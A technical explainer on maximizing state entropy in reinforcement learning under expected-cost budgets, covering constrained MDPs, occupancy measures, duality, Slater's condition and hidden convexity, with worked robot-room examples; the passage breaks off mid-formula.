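# Maximizing state entropy under cost budgets: the convex constrained Markov decision problem, its algorithms and their results

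## The task: visit as much as possible within a cost budget

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. Usually a designer supplies a numerical reward after each action, and the agent learns to maximize the total. In constrained state-entropy maximization, the agent instead learns without a reward to spread its time as evenly as possible over the situations it can reach, while keeping some measured cost, such as damage, energy use or time in dangerous places, within a budget on average. The learned behavior can then serve as a starting point for learning a task specified later.

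### A robot in four rooms

Suppose a small wheeled robot moves around a flat where a hall connects a kitchen, a study and a workshop. Screws on the workshop floor damage the robot's wheels. At each time step, the robot's state is the room it is in, and its action is either to stay or to go through a door. Here the action determines the next room, but in general it determines only the probabilities of the next state, since a door might stick, for example. The states, the actions, these fixed transition probabilities and a distribution over starting states make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

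A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, an agent in the hall might take each of the three doors with probability one third, and in any other room stay with probability two thirds and return to the hall with probability one third. This policy is stationary because the probabilities are the same at every time step.

The robot runs in episodes of T steps, say 100, and starts again after each one. T is called the horizon. Many theoretical papers instead use an endless run with discounting, which gives a step t steps ahead the weight γ^t, where γ is a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a step 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as the present one. Discounting makes the mathematics easier but suits physical budgets badly. Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, give the example of an electric vehicle limited by its battery capacity. Energy used late in the trip drains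 the battery as much as energy used early, so they add up costs over a finite horizon without discounting.

The cost signal is a second number that follows each action. The robot's cost is 1 for every step in the workshop and 0 elsewhere. An MDP with one or more such costs, each with a limit on its expected total, is a constrained MDP (CMDP). With a budget d of 10 and a horizon of 100, the robot may spend up to ten steps per episode in the workshop on average.

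### Why train an agent to cover its states

In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) ask what an agent might usefully learn to do without a reward signal. One answer is to reach every state. In *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2021) compare such an agent to an infant, who explores its surroundings almost exhaustively before it knows what it will need to do there.

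They also make a more exact argument based on regret, the gap between how well an agent does and how well it could have done. If one state will later be named as the goal and the agent doesn't know which, a policy that visits all states equally often minimizes the worst-case regret. A policy that rarely enters the study will do badly if the goal turns out to be there. Even coverage also helps when the later reward is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere, because the agent will at least come across the places where it is not zero. Adamczyk and Kamoski (2026) similarly argue in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* that uniform long-run coverage is a useful pretraining objective for collecting data when no external reward exists.

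An agent could also use a task-free phase to learn a model of how the environment responds to actions, or a reward function that transfers to new tasks. Mutti and colleagues prefer to learn an exploration policy because they expect a model to fail when the environment changes, and because an agent with a transferable reward function still has to learn a policy. They present this as an intuition, and the support for it depends on how much the exploration policy speeds up later learning.

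### State entropy, and what it does near a hazard

State entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its visits. If ρ(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, the entropy is

$$H(\rho) = -\sum_s \rho(s)\log \rho(s).$$

With logarithms to base 2, entropy is measured in bits. A robot that spends a quarter of its time in each of four rooms has a state entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four states. A robot that spends 97 percent of its time in one room and 1 percent in each of the other three has a state entropy of only 0.24 bits, although it also visits every room. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of rooms visited, which is 4 for the first robot and about 1.2 for the second.

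The policy above, with its three equally likely doors, splits the robot's time evenly in the long run. The robot therefore spends 25 of every 100 steps in the workshop, two and a half times the budget. Entropy is highest when every reachable state gets an equal share of the time, including one with screws on the floor. The table gives the long-run figures for four ways of dividing the robot's time.

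| Share of time in hall, kitchen, study, workshop (percent) | State entropy (bits) | Cost per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 2.00 | 25 |
| 30, 30, 30, 10 | 1.90 | 10 |
| 33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓, 0 | 1.58 | 0 |

The third row shows the best the robot can do within a budget of 10. The only change to the policy is that the robot leaves the workshop one step after entering it. Cutting the cost from 25 to 10 lowers entropy by only 0.10 bits, but cutting it from 10 to 0 lowers entropy by another 0.32, because entropy falls steeply when a rarely visited state is no longer visited at all. A small budget can therefore add a good deal of coverage.

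Yang and Spaan mention an agent that runs a power network, where unlimited exploration could cause a blackout. Mutti and colleagues assume that every policy makes the environment ergodic, which roughly means that the agent can always get from any state to any other, and they say that this excludes dangerous states. The assumption excludes a staircase that the robot falls down and cannot climb, but not the workshop, which the robot can leave at any time. When Yang and Spaan ran MEPOL, the algorithm of Mutti and colleagues, in environments with marked hazards, the trained agents covered the unsafe areas along with the rest.

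### Two things that are not state entropy

Policy entropy is the randomness of the action choice in a given state. It can be low when state entropy is high, or the reverse. If the four rooms formed a ring, a robot that always went clockwise would have zero policy entropy and the full 2 bits of state entropy. A robot that picked each small wheel movement at random would have the highest possible policy entropy but might stay in the hall for the whole episode.

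The distinction matters because many standard algorithms maximize policy entropy. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) describes one with a safety constraint, SAC-Lagrangian, which learns separate estimates of future reward and future cost and adjusts two weights during training, one on randomness and one on safety. Yang and Spaan object that an agent trained this way tends to behave in diverse ways but does not necessarily explore efficiently. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) goes further and argues that maximizing policy entropy is poor practice for cooperating agents under strict safety requirements. One possible reason is that a random action taken beside a hazard may lead an agent into it.

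Novelty bonuses come closer to the goal. The designer adds a reward for states the agent has seldom seen, and the bonus shrinks as visits add up. Yang and Spaan point out that such bonuses are meant to affect learning only "transiently". This works when there is a task, because the bonus gets the agent to explore and the task reward then takes over, but without a task no other reward replaces the bonus as it fades. A bonus based on lifetime counts can also even out visits over the whole of training while leaving a narrow final policy. For example, a robot that spent one week in each room has balanced counts, but its final policy may still keep it in the workshop. State entropy, as a training objective, depends on the visits the policy itself produces, so it still applies when training stops.

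### Why no fixed reward expresses the goal

The designer cannot write down a reward for each room once and use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, because the value of a visit depends on how often the agent already makes it. For the robot that spends 97 percent of its time in the hall, a little more time in the kitchen raises the entropy a lot. The relevant quantity is the negative logarithm of the room's share of that time, which is 0.04 bits for the hall and 6.6 for the kitchen. If the designer uses those numbers as fixed rewards, the robot moves to the rarely visited rooms and stays there. The hall then becomes the rarely visited room, and the rewards are no longer correct.

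*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves this. For any fixed reward over states and actions, some optimal policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. But in some environments, including the flat, no deterministic policy maximizes entropy. A deterministic robot always takes the same door from the hall, so it settles into at most two rooms, which gives at most 1 bit of entropy. So no fixed reward has exactly the maximum-entropy policies as its optimal policies. A reward that is equal everywhere makes the even policy optimal, but it also makes every other policy optimal, including the one that never leaves the hall.

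Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) describe how the same obstacle affects algorithms in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*. Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. This requires an objective that is a sum over steps. Entropy isn't such a sum because it depends on the whole distribution of visits. The methods that work handle this by computing a reward from the current visits, using it for one update, and then recomputing it.

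A safety cost makes a single reward harder still to design, since its author would have to fix the exchange rate between coverage and damage in advance. Yang and Spaan conclude that safety belongs in a constraint. Their version of the problem is

$$\max_\pi \; H(\rho_\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right] \le d,$$

where π is the policy, ρ_π is the distribution of states it visits, averaged over the T steps of an episode, and c_t is the cost at step t. The designer then chooses d, in battery charge or steps among the screws, which is an easier number to defend than an exchange rate.

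### What the budget promises

A policy satisfies an expected-cost budget if its total cost per episode, averaged over many episodes, is at or below the limit. The budget does not limit the cost of any single episode or the costs the agent incurs while it is still learning.

A robot that stays out of the workshop in four episodes out of five and spends 50 steps there in the fifth meets a budget of 10 exactly, because the budget limits only the average cost. How much this matters depends on the size of the budget. When costs are never negative, the chance that an episode costs x or more is at most d/x, where d is the budget (Markov's inequality). A budget of 10 therefore allows 50 or more workshop steps in up to one episode in five, which is too often if 50 steps ruin the wheels. With a budget of 0.05, the robot enters the workshop in at most one episode in twenty.

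In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) define safety as remaining in a safe set with high probability. Because they see no straightforward way to optimize a policy under that requirement, they replace it with a constraint on averages. They report that the safety guarantee still holds for episodic tasks, and up to a given time horizon for tasks that do not end.

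A stricter option is to forbid some actions. *Guardian* (2025) uses an external rule that marks each action in each state as permitted or not, and allows only policies that never take a forbidden action. The rule applies at every step, but someone must be able to write it beforehand, and a robot banned from the workshop learns nothing about it.

According to *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), when a budget limits expected visit frequencies, the only optimal policy can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from the agent's current state. The result concerns processes that can settle into separate groups of states. Limits on each individual run do not have this effect.

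### A short history

Work on cost constraints is older than work on maximizing state entropy. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) gave a unified treatment of controllers that minimize one cost while keeping others under set limits, with delays, losses and throughput as typical quantities. The objective there was an ordinary cost rather than state entropy.

Hazan and colleagues introduced provable algorithms for maximizing the entropy of state visitation in a December 2018 preprint, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. Their method builds a mixture of policies, adding one each round. The problem is convex in the visit frequencies but not in the policy, and most later theory uses this convexity. Zahavy and colleagues then placed constrained MDPs and pure exploration in one family of problems.

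In 2021, MEPOL made the unconstrained problem practical for simulated robots with dozens of dimensions. It trains a single policy, rather than the mixture of policies that Hazan and colleagues' method returns, and estimates entropy from the distances between visited states. In 2023, Yang and Spaan published Constrained Entropy Maximization (CEM), which adds the expected-cost budget to a MEPOL-style learner.

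A separate line of work established guarantees for the constrained problem. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proved global convergence for a method that alternately updates the policy and a penalty weight on cost. Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction*, extended that work with convergence rates for the optimality gap and the constraint violation, both averaged over the training run. The average violation can be small even when the final policy exceeds the budget, and the final policy is usually the one that gets used. Wolf and colleagues (2026) proved a guarantee for the final policy in environments with finitely many states and actions. For continuous control, they provide only experiments.

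## Stating the problem as a convex program over visitation frequencies

An agent's visits depend on its policy in a complicated way. Whether the robot reaches a distant room, for example, depends on the product of the probabilities of every move on the way there. The problem is simpler when the unknowns are the shares of time themselves, because the rules of the environment become linear equations and the expected cost becomes a weighted sum of the shares. Entropy is a concave function of the shares, which means that the entropy of a weighted average of two sets of shares is at least the weighted average of their entropies. Maximizing a concave function under linear constraints is a convex program, so every local optimum is also a global one.

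### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure λ(s, a) of a policy is the share of time the agent spends in state s taking action a. For an endless discounted run it is

$$\lambda_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. In *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic and Scherf (2025) explain that if the run stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, then λ(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at the last step. As γ approaches 1, λ(s, a) approaches the long-run fraction of steps on which the agent is in s and takes a. Summing λ(s, a) over the actions gives ρ(s), the share of time in state s.

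In the four-room flat, the best long-run policy within a budget of 10 workshop steps per 100 has the robot spend 30 percent of its time in each of the hall, kitchen and study, and 10 percent in the workshop. The policy's occupancy measure splits these shares by action. The robot spends 10 percent of all steps going through each of the three doors out of the hall. It spends 20 percent staying in the kitchen and 10 percent leaving it, and the study has the same split. It spends the remaining 10 percent leaving the workshop.

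### Flow constraints and the polytope

Not every table of shares that adds up to 1 belongs to a policy. The robot cannot leave the kitchen more often than it enters, for instance. An occupancy measure must satisfy one flow equation for each state s:

$$\sum_a \lambda(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s\mid s',a')\,\lambda(s',a'), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where μ is the distribution of starting states and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The left side is the time the agent spends in s. The right side counts the same time by how the agent got there, either by starting in s or by a move from some state s′ one step earlier. In the long-run version the first term disappears and γ becomes 1, and the requirement that the shares add up to 1 becomes a separate equation. For the kitchen, the steps in which the robot stays cancel from both sides. What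 remains is that the robot leaves the kitchen as often as it goes through the kitchen door from the hall, which is 10 percent of steps in each case.

Because the equations are linear, their non-negative solutions form a polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. The flat has ten state-action pairs, four in the hall and two in each of the other rooms, so its polytope lies in ten-dimensional space.

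To get a policy back from a point λ in the polytope, divide by the time spent in each state:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\lambda(s,a)}{\rho(s)}.$$

In the kitchen, staying accounts for 20 of the 30 percent, so the robot stays with probability two thirds. In a state with no visits, the policy can choose any action. This policy produces the shares in λ.Putting λ(s, a) = ρ(s)π(a | s) into the flow equations leaves one linear equation per state, with only ρ unknown. These equations have a single solution because no nonzero vector equals its own discounted average over next states. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) proves this by showing that averaging never increases the largest entry of a vector and multiplying by γ shrinks it.

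Hazan and colleagues use the same formula to show that memory does not make any more state distributions achievable. Applied to any policy, even one that depends on the whole history, the formula gives a stationary policy with the same state distribution. For example, an agent might toss a coin at the start and follow one of two policies from then on. Its occupancy measure is the average of the two policies' measures, and a single stationary policy can match it without the initial toss. In practice, this is what it means for the achievable set to be convex.

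In the long-run version, if the robot always stays where it is, its shares depend on where it started, so the flow equations have more than one solution for that policy. Belomestny and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that every policy has exactly one long-run distribution.

### Entropy and cost as functions of the shares

The expected cost per step is the sum of c(s, a)λ(s, a) over all state-action pairs, which is linear in λ. The budget therefore cuts the polytope with a single plane, and what remains is a smaller polytope. From here on d is a budget per step, so 10 workshop steps per 100 become d = 0.1. The whole problem is

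$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; -\sum_s \rho(s)\log\rho(s) \quad\text{subject to the flow equations and}\quad \sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\lambda(s,a)\le d.$$

With an ordinary reward in place of entropy, this would be the linear program that researchers have long used for constrained MDPs. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* treats the general case, where the objective is any concave function of λ and the constraint any convex one. The constraint therefore need not be a cost; for example, Wolf and colleagues also limit how far the agent's occupancy measure may drift from that of a reference policy.

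State entropy is strictly concave in ρ, because the curve −x log x bends downward everywhere, so the best state distribution is unique. Entropy is also concave in λ, but not strictly, because different occupancy measures can have the same ρ. For example, an agent that circles through three rooms clockwise and one that circles counterclockwise both spend a third of their time in each room. Any blend of their occupancy measures has the same state entropy, so the optimal policy need not be unique.

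Wolf and colleagues maximize the entropy of λ, the state-action entropy, which is strictly concave in λ. It equals the state entropy plus the policy entropy averaged over the visited states, so it also rewards the agent for acting at random. The two objectives can have different optima. In the flat with no budget constraint, state-action entropy is highest when all ten state-action pairs have an equal share. The robot then spends 40 percent of its time in the hall, because the hall has more doors, and 20 percent in each other room. Its state entropy is 1.92 bits, below the maximum of 2. Experiments that report state-action entropy therefore measure randomness in the actions as well as coverage of the states.

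The convex program covers only the entropy of the average visits, not the average entropy of single runs. A robot that spends one whole episode in the kitchen and the next in the study scores 1 bit by the first measure and 0 by the second. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, show that stationary policies are generally not good enough for the single-run objective, but deterministic policies with memory are. They also show that finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases.

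### A price on cost and the pseudo-reward

The usual way to handle the budget is to charge for cost. With a price, or multiplier, ω ≥ 0 on each unit, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\lambda,\omega) = H(\rho) - \omega\Big(\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\lambda(s,a) - d\Big).$$

Its derivative with respect to λ(s, a) measures how much a little more time in that state and action is worth. When the cost depends only on the state, the derivative is

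$$r(s) = -\log\rho(s) - 1 - \omega\,c(s).$$

This is the pseudo-reward, which is high in states the agent seldom visits and lower in costly ones. The −1 doesn't affect how policies rank, because the shares always add up to 1 and so every policy receives the same deduction.

The pseudo-reward gives a test for whether a policy is optimal. Take an occupancy measure λ* that satisfies the flow equations and the budget, and hold the pseudo-reward fixed at the values it has there. Then λ* is optimal if, for some ω ≥ 0, no policy earns a higher average pseudo-reward, and if ω is zero unless λ* uses the whole budget. To see why, compare λ* with any other occupancy measure λ′ that stays within the budget:

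$$H(\rho') - H(\rho^*) \;\le\; \sum_{s,a}\big(-\log\rho^*(s)-1\big)\big(\lambda'-\lambda^*\big) \;\le\; \omega\sum_{s,a} c\,\big(\lambda'-\lambda^*\big) \;\le\; 0.$$

The first inequality holds because a concave function lies below its tangent. The second restates that λ′ yields no more pseudo-reward than λ*. The third holds because λ′ has cost at most d, and either ω is zero or λ* has cost d.

With the pseudo-reward fixed, checking the second inequality is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so the Bellman equation, which fails for entropy itself, applies again. The multipliers on the flow equations are the state values v(s). For every action, v(s) is at least r(s) plus the discounted value of the next state, with equality for the actions the policy uses. However, the pseudo-reward changes whenever the policy does. Milosevic and Scherf point out that Q-learning, which learns the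 value of each action directly from the Bellman equation, therefore doesn't work for such objectives without modification, whereas methods that improve the current policy in small steps do.

### When the agent spends the whole budget

If the best unconstrained policy exceeds the cost budget d, the best constrained policy has a cost of exactly d. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an ordinary reward, and the argument carries over to entropy. Let λᵘ be an unconstrained optimum, which costs more than d and has higher entropy than the constrained optimum λ*. If λ* cost less than d, we could mix a small share of λᵘ into it. The mixture would have higher entropy than λ* because entropy is concave. Its cost would be the weighted average of the two costs, which stays within d if the share of λᵘ is small enough. This contradicts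 the optimality of λ*.

The argument holds only if every unconstrained optimum exceeds the budget. Checking one is enough when cost depends only on the state, since all of them share the same ρ, but their costs can differ when cost depends on the action. For example, if turning left uses energy and turning right does not, the clockwise and counterclockwise tours of three rooms have equal coverage but different costs, and the agent may be able to take the one that uses no energy.

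An agent with a binding budget aims exactly at the limit, which is a safety risk because even a small error in estimating its cost can put it over budget. A designer who wants the true average to stay below 0.1 would have to train with a smaller budget.

### Three rooms with one hazard

Suppose an agent moves among three rooms, A, B and C, and at each step can go to any room or stay where it is. Each step in C costs 1, and the long-run average cost must be at most 0.1. The agent can achieve any division of its time among the rooms by drawing its next room from the desired distribution at every step. Entropy here is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), because natural logarithms make the algebra cleaner.

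Without the budget, the agent would spend a third of its time in each room, with entropy ln 3 = 1.099 and cost 0.333. That exceeds 0.1, so the optimum spends the budget in full and ρ(C) = 0.1. The remaining 0.9 is best split evenly, which gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) and an entropy of 0.949. The multiplier must make the pseudo-reward equal in all three rooms:

$$-\ln 0.45 - 1 = -\ln 0.10 - 1 - \omega, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \omega = \ln 4.5 = 1.504.$$

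The pseudo-reward is then −0.20 everywhere, which passes the test for optimality. However, an agent cannot learn the solution from a reward that is equal everywhere. Later sections follow three algorithms that reach the solution on this example.

The multiplier also measures how fast the best achievable entropy rises as the budget grows. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version for constrained MDPs with ordinary rewards, where the optimal multiplier is a slope of the best achievable value as the limit changes. Here the best entropy for a budget d below one third has slope ln((1 − d)/2d), which is 1.504 at d = 0.1. Raising the budget from 0.10 to 0.11 should therefore add about 0.015 nats, and the exact gain is 0.0145.

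| Budget per step | Best shares of A, B, C | Entropy (nats) | Multiplier ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓ or more | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.099 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.055 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.949 | 1.504 |
| 0.01 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 0.742 | 3.902 |
| 0.001 | 0.4995, 0.4995, 0.001 | 0.700 | 6.214 |
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.693 | none |

### Slater's condition and a budget of zero

The last row of the table has no multiplier. With a budget of zero, the agent must avoid C entirely, and it maximizes entropy by splitting its time equally between A and B, for an entropy of ln 2. But the pseudo-reward of C contains −ln ρ(C), which grows without limit as ρ(C) approaches zero. Under any finite penalty on C, the agent therefore still gains by visiting C occasionally.

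The dual function shows the same thing. For each ω, it gives the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach, and in this example it is

$$D(\omega) = \ln\left(2 + e^{-\omega}\right) + \omega d.$$

At d = 0.1, D reaches its minimum of 0.949 at ω = 1.504, and this minimum equals the highest entropy possible within the budget. At d = 0, D keeps falling toward ln 2 (about 0.6931) as ω grows, without reaching it. At ω = 5, for example, D is 0.6965 and the best agent still spends 0.34 percent of its time in C.

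Slater's condition excludes this case. It requires some policy to satisfy every constraint with room to spare. With d = 0.1, a policy that stays out of C costs 0 and has 0.1 to spare. With d = 0 no policy has anything to spare, because costs are never negative. Under Slater's condition a finite multiplier exists and the lowest dual value equals the best entropy, a property called strong duality. The condition also limits how large the multiplier can be. If a policy with entropy H₀ has ξ to spare, then D(ω) is at least H₀ + ωξ for every ω. At the optimal multiplier D equals the best entropy H*, so

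$$\omega \le \frac{H^* - H_0}{\xi}.$$

For the three rooms, the policy that avoids C gives an upper bound on the multiplier of (0.949 − 0.693)/0.1 = 2.56, compared with its true value of 1.504. Primal-dual algorithms can use this bound to cap the multiplier. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods* does this, and argues that prior knowledge of the problem often makes it easy to find a policy that stays strictly under the budget. This is plausible for a battery limit, but not when the budget is already the lowest achievable cost.

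Wolf and colleagues instead assume strong duality with a finite multiplier, which they correctly describe as weaker than Slater's condition. They add that a feasible point is enough when the safety constraint is linear. The three rooms with a budget of zero are a counterexample for exact entropy, since the constraint is linear and feasible policies exist, but there is no finite multiplier. State-action entropy has the same problem, because its slope is unbounded for moves into C. Linear constraints guarantee a finite multiplier if some feasible point lies in the interior of the polytope, away from its faces, or if the objective has a finite slope everywhere. In the example, every feasible point lies on the face where ρ(C) = 0.

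Replacing log ρ(s) with log(ρ(s) + σ), for a small positive σ, makes the slope finite again. Hazan and colleagues do this because their algorithm also needs a bounded slope. With σ = 0.001, any multiplier above about 7.2 keeps the agent out of C completely. Wolf and colleagues' remark is right for smooth objectives, which their convergence theorem assumes. But to extend their guarantee to exact entropy, they assume that the original problem has a finite multiplier, and it has none when the budget is zero.

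*Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity* (Fatkhullin, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that works whether or not the original problem satisfies Slater's condition. It solves a series of modified subproblems, each of which satisfies the condition by construction. For smooth problems with target error ε, the method needs on the order of 1/ε² gradient and function evaluations without Slater's condition, ignoring logarithmic factors. This falls to 1/(θε) when some policy stays under budget by θ. The method also assumes bounded slopes, so exact entropy would need smoothing here too. The simplest remedy for a designer is to set a small positive budget. The multiplier grows only logarithmically as the budget shrinks, and is about 6 at a budget of one step in a thousand.

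### Finite horizons break the convexity of stationary policies

The flow equations above describe runs that never end. Robots usually work in episodes of fixed length, where the visitation frequencies that stationary policies can achieve may not form a convex set.

In a chain of three states, A, B and C, an agent starts in A and takes two steps. At each step it moves from A to B with probability p or from B to C with probability q, and otherwise stays where it is. Each state's share is the expected fraction of steps that end in it. The shares of A, B and C are (0, 0.5, 0.5) if the agent always moves on and (1, 0, 0) if it always stays. If it tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between these two policies, the shares are their average, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

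No stationary policy achieves this average. The agent's share of time in A is

$$\rho(A) = \tfrac12\big[(1-p) + (1-p)^2\big],$$

which equals 0.5 only if 1 − p = 0.618, so p = 0.382. Its share of time in C is pq/2, which is then at most 0.191, short of 0.25. The stationary agent must use the same p at both moves. To match the coin, an agent that is still in A after the first move should stay there for certain.

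Discounted runs avoid the problem because the future looks the same from every step. In an episode, the agent has less time left at the second move than at the first, and a good policy may depend on that. The repair is to make time part of the state, so that "in A with two moves left" and "in A with one move left" are different states. The unknowns become λ_t(s, a), one table for each step, and the flow equations link each table to the next:

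$$\sum_a\lambda_{t+1}(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\lambda_t(s',a').$$

These equations are linear, so the achievable set is again a polytope. The recovered policy may now depend on the time step, and the number of unknowns grows in proportion to the horizon. The designer must still compute entropy from the time-averaged shares of A, B and C, because the entropy of the enlarged states would also reward the agent for the passing of time.

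In this chain, restricting the policy to be stationary lowers the maximum entropy only slightly, from 1.099 to 1.087 nats. A time-dependent policy reaches the higher value by spending exactly a third of the counted time in each state. It leaves A with probability two thirds at the first move, then stays if it is in A and moves on if it is in B. But the convex theory does not apply to the stationary version, which matters for methods such as CEM that work with finite horizons.

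### Hidden convexity

Hazan and colleagues note that the convex program can be solved directly, and the policy computed from its solution, when the environment is small and its transition probabilities are known. Often neither condition holds. A program with one unknown for every state-action pair is too large to solve for a game such as chess, and a robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states. The usual approach is to write the policy as a function with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and to improve θ step by step.

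The problem is no longer convex when it is written in terms of the policy. If C in the chain is dangerous, a policy that always leaves A but never leaves B is safe because it never reaches C, and so is a policy that never leaves A but would always leave B. Averaging their action probabilities gives an unsafe policy, which leaves each state with probability one half and so reaches C within two moves a quarter of the time. Ding and colleagues prove with another small example that the set of policies within a limit need not be convex, and that even an ordinary expected reward need not be concave in the policy.

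Hazan and colleagues use a tree with six states to prove that state entropy isn't concave in the policy either. An agent goes left or right from the root, then chooses between end states 1 and 2 on the left or 2 and 3 on the right. One policy goes left with probability two thirds, splits evenly between 1 and 2 there, and always picks 3 on the right. This policy and its mirror image each reach every end state a third of the time. But averaging their action probabilities in each state gives a policy that reaches the end states with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, so its entropy is lower than that of either.

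The problem in θ is still hidden convex, which is the term Fatkhullin and colleagues use for a problem that an invertible change of variables makes convex. Here the change of variables is the map from θ to the occupancy measure. An algorithm never needs to compute the inverse, but its existence rules out local optima that are not global. Suppose that θ satisfies the budget but is not optimal. Every point on the straight line in the polytope from the occupancy measure of θ to the optimal one satisfies the budget, and by concavity every point after the start has higher entropy. If the inverse map is continuous, a short step along this line corresponds to a small change in θ. Some small change therefore raises the entropy within the budget, so θ is not a local optimum.

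One can also compute the gradient without solving for the occupancy measure. By the chain rule, the gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to θ equals the ordinary policy gradient with the reward fixed at the current pseudo-reward, up to a constant factor that depends on how a paper scales its rewards. An existing policy-gradient program can therefore take the gradient step, given an estimate of the visitation frequencies that determine the pseudo-reward.

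How much this helps depends on how the policy is parameterized. Wolf and colleagues require the map from parameters to visitation frequencies to be locally invertible, with an inverse that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. They verify this for policies that have a separate score for each action in each state and use a softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so they fix one action's score at zero to make the map invertible. They also assume that the agent can start in any state, which gives every state some visits. Because they limit the size of the scores, these policies can approach deterministic ones but not reach them. Scores on the order of log(|𝒜|/ε), where |𝒜| is the number of actions, suffice to come within ε of any policy.

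The argument can fail when the policy has fewer parameters. If the agent on the chain must use the same probability of moving on in A and B, its achievable shares form a curve inside the triangle of possible distributions. The straight line toward the optimum leaves that curve at once, so no small change in the parameter can follow it. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods* excludes such cases by assuming that the parameters can come arbitrarily close to every occupancy measure in the polytope. A large neural network may roughly satisfy this assumption, but this is hard to check. Milosevic and Scherf are more cautious and describe policy optimization with deep networks as a search for a local optimum, whether the objective is entropy or an ordinary reward.

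## Measuring coverage and cost from sampled trajectories

Outside small examples, nobody knows a policy's visitation frequencies or its expected cost exactly. The algorithm estimates both from recorded runs of the policy. The results depend on choices the designer makes before training.

### Which variables count as coverage

A robot's state usually includes more than its position. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, has 29 state variables. Mutti and colleagues gave the policy all 29 as input but measured entropy over only seven: three for position and four for the orientation of the torso. For a humanoid they measured it over 24 of 47 variables, and for a robotic hand 24 of 63.

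They left out velocities because the readings were spiky, which can spoil an entropy estimate unless they are normalized, and because spreading out the velocities can work against spreading out the positions. The choice of variables also affects how useful the policy is for later tasks. When Mutti and colleagues trained Ant to walk away from its starting point, a policy first trained to cover only positions on the floor learned faster than one first trained on all seven variables, though both learned the task.

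In their experiment with a cart that balances a pole, Wolf and colleagues instead measured coverage over the cart's position, the pole's angle and the velocities of both, so the agent got credit for moving at many speeds as well as for reaching many positions and angles.

### Horizon and budget

The horizon T determines which states the agent can reach. Mutti and colleagues trained policies with different horizons in a continuous four-room grid world, then ran each policy for other numbers of steps. The policy trained on 200 steps had learned to spread out over the places that were easy to reach, and it covered the rooms poorly when it ran for longer. A humanoid on open ground did not have this problem, probably because no walls made some places much harder to reach than others. Yang and Spaan suggest using the horizon of the task the agent will eventually face, or tuning T if that task is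 unknown.

The budget can be a total per episode, as in Yang and Spaan's work, or a discounted rate, as in Wolf and colleagues'. The two are not interchangeable, because discounting gives earlier costs more weight. Suppose a robot spends ten of its 100 steps among the screws, and γ is 0.99. Its discounted cost rate is 0.096 if those are its first ten steps and 0.039 if they are its last ten. A limit of 0.05 would forbid the early visit and permit the late one, although both wear the wheels equally.

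The scale of the cost also matters. In Wolf and colleagues' grid world, a step in a hole costs 50, any other step costs −0.001, and the average must not exceed zero, so the agent can spend about 0.002 percent of its time in holes. They also tested a hole cost of 2, which enlarges this budget to 0.05 percent. For the cart, they charge the distance by which it overshoots its track limits, whereas Yang and Spaan charge 1 for every unsafe step, so a cost of 0.1 means something different in each experiment.

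### Counting visits

When there are finitely many states, the simplest estimate of the occupancy measure is a table of counts. From B sampled runs of T steps each, the discounted version is

$$\hat\lambda(s,a) = \frac{1-\gamma}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\big[s_t^{(b)}=s,\;a_t^{(b)}=a\big],$$

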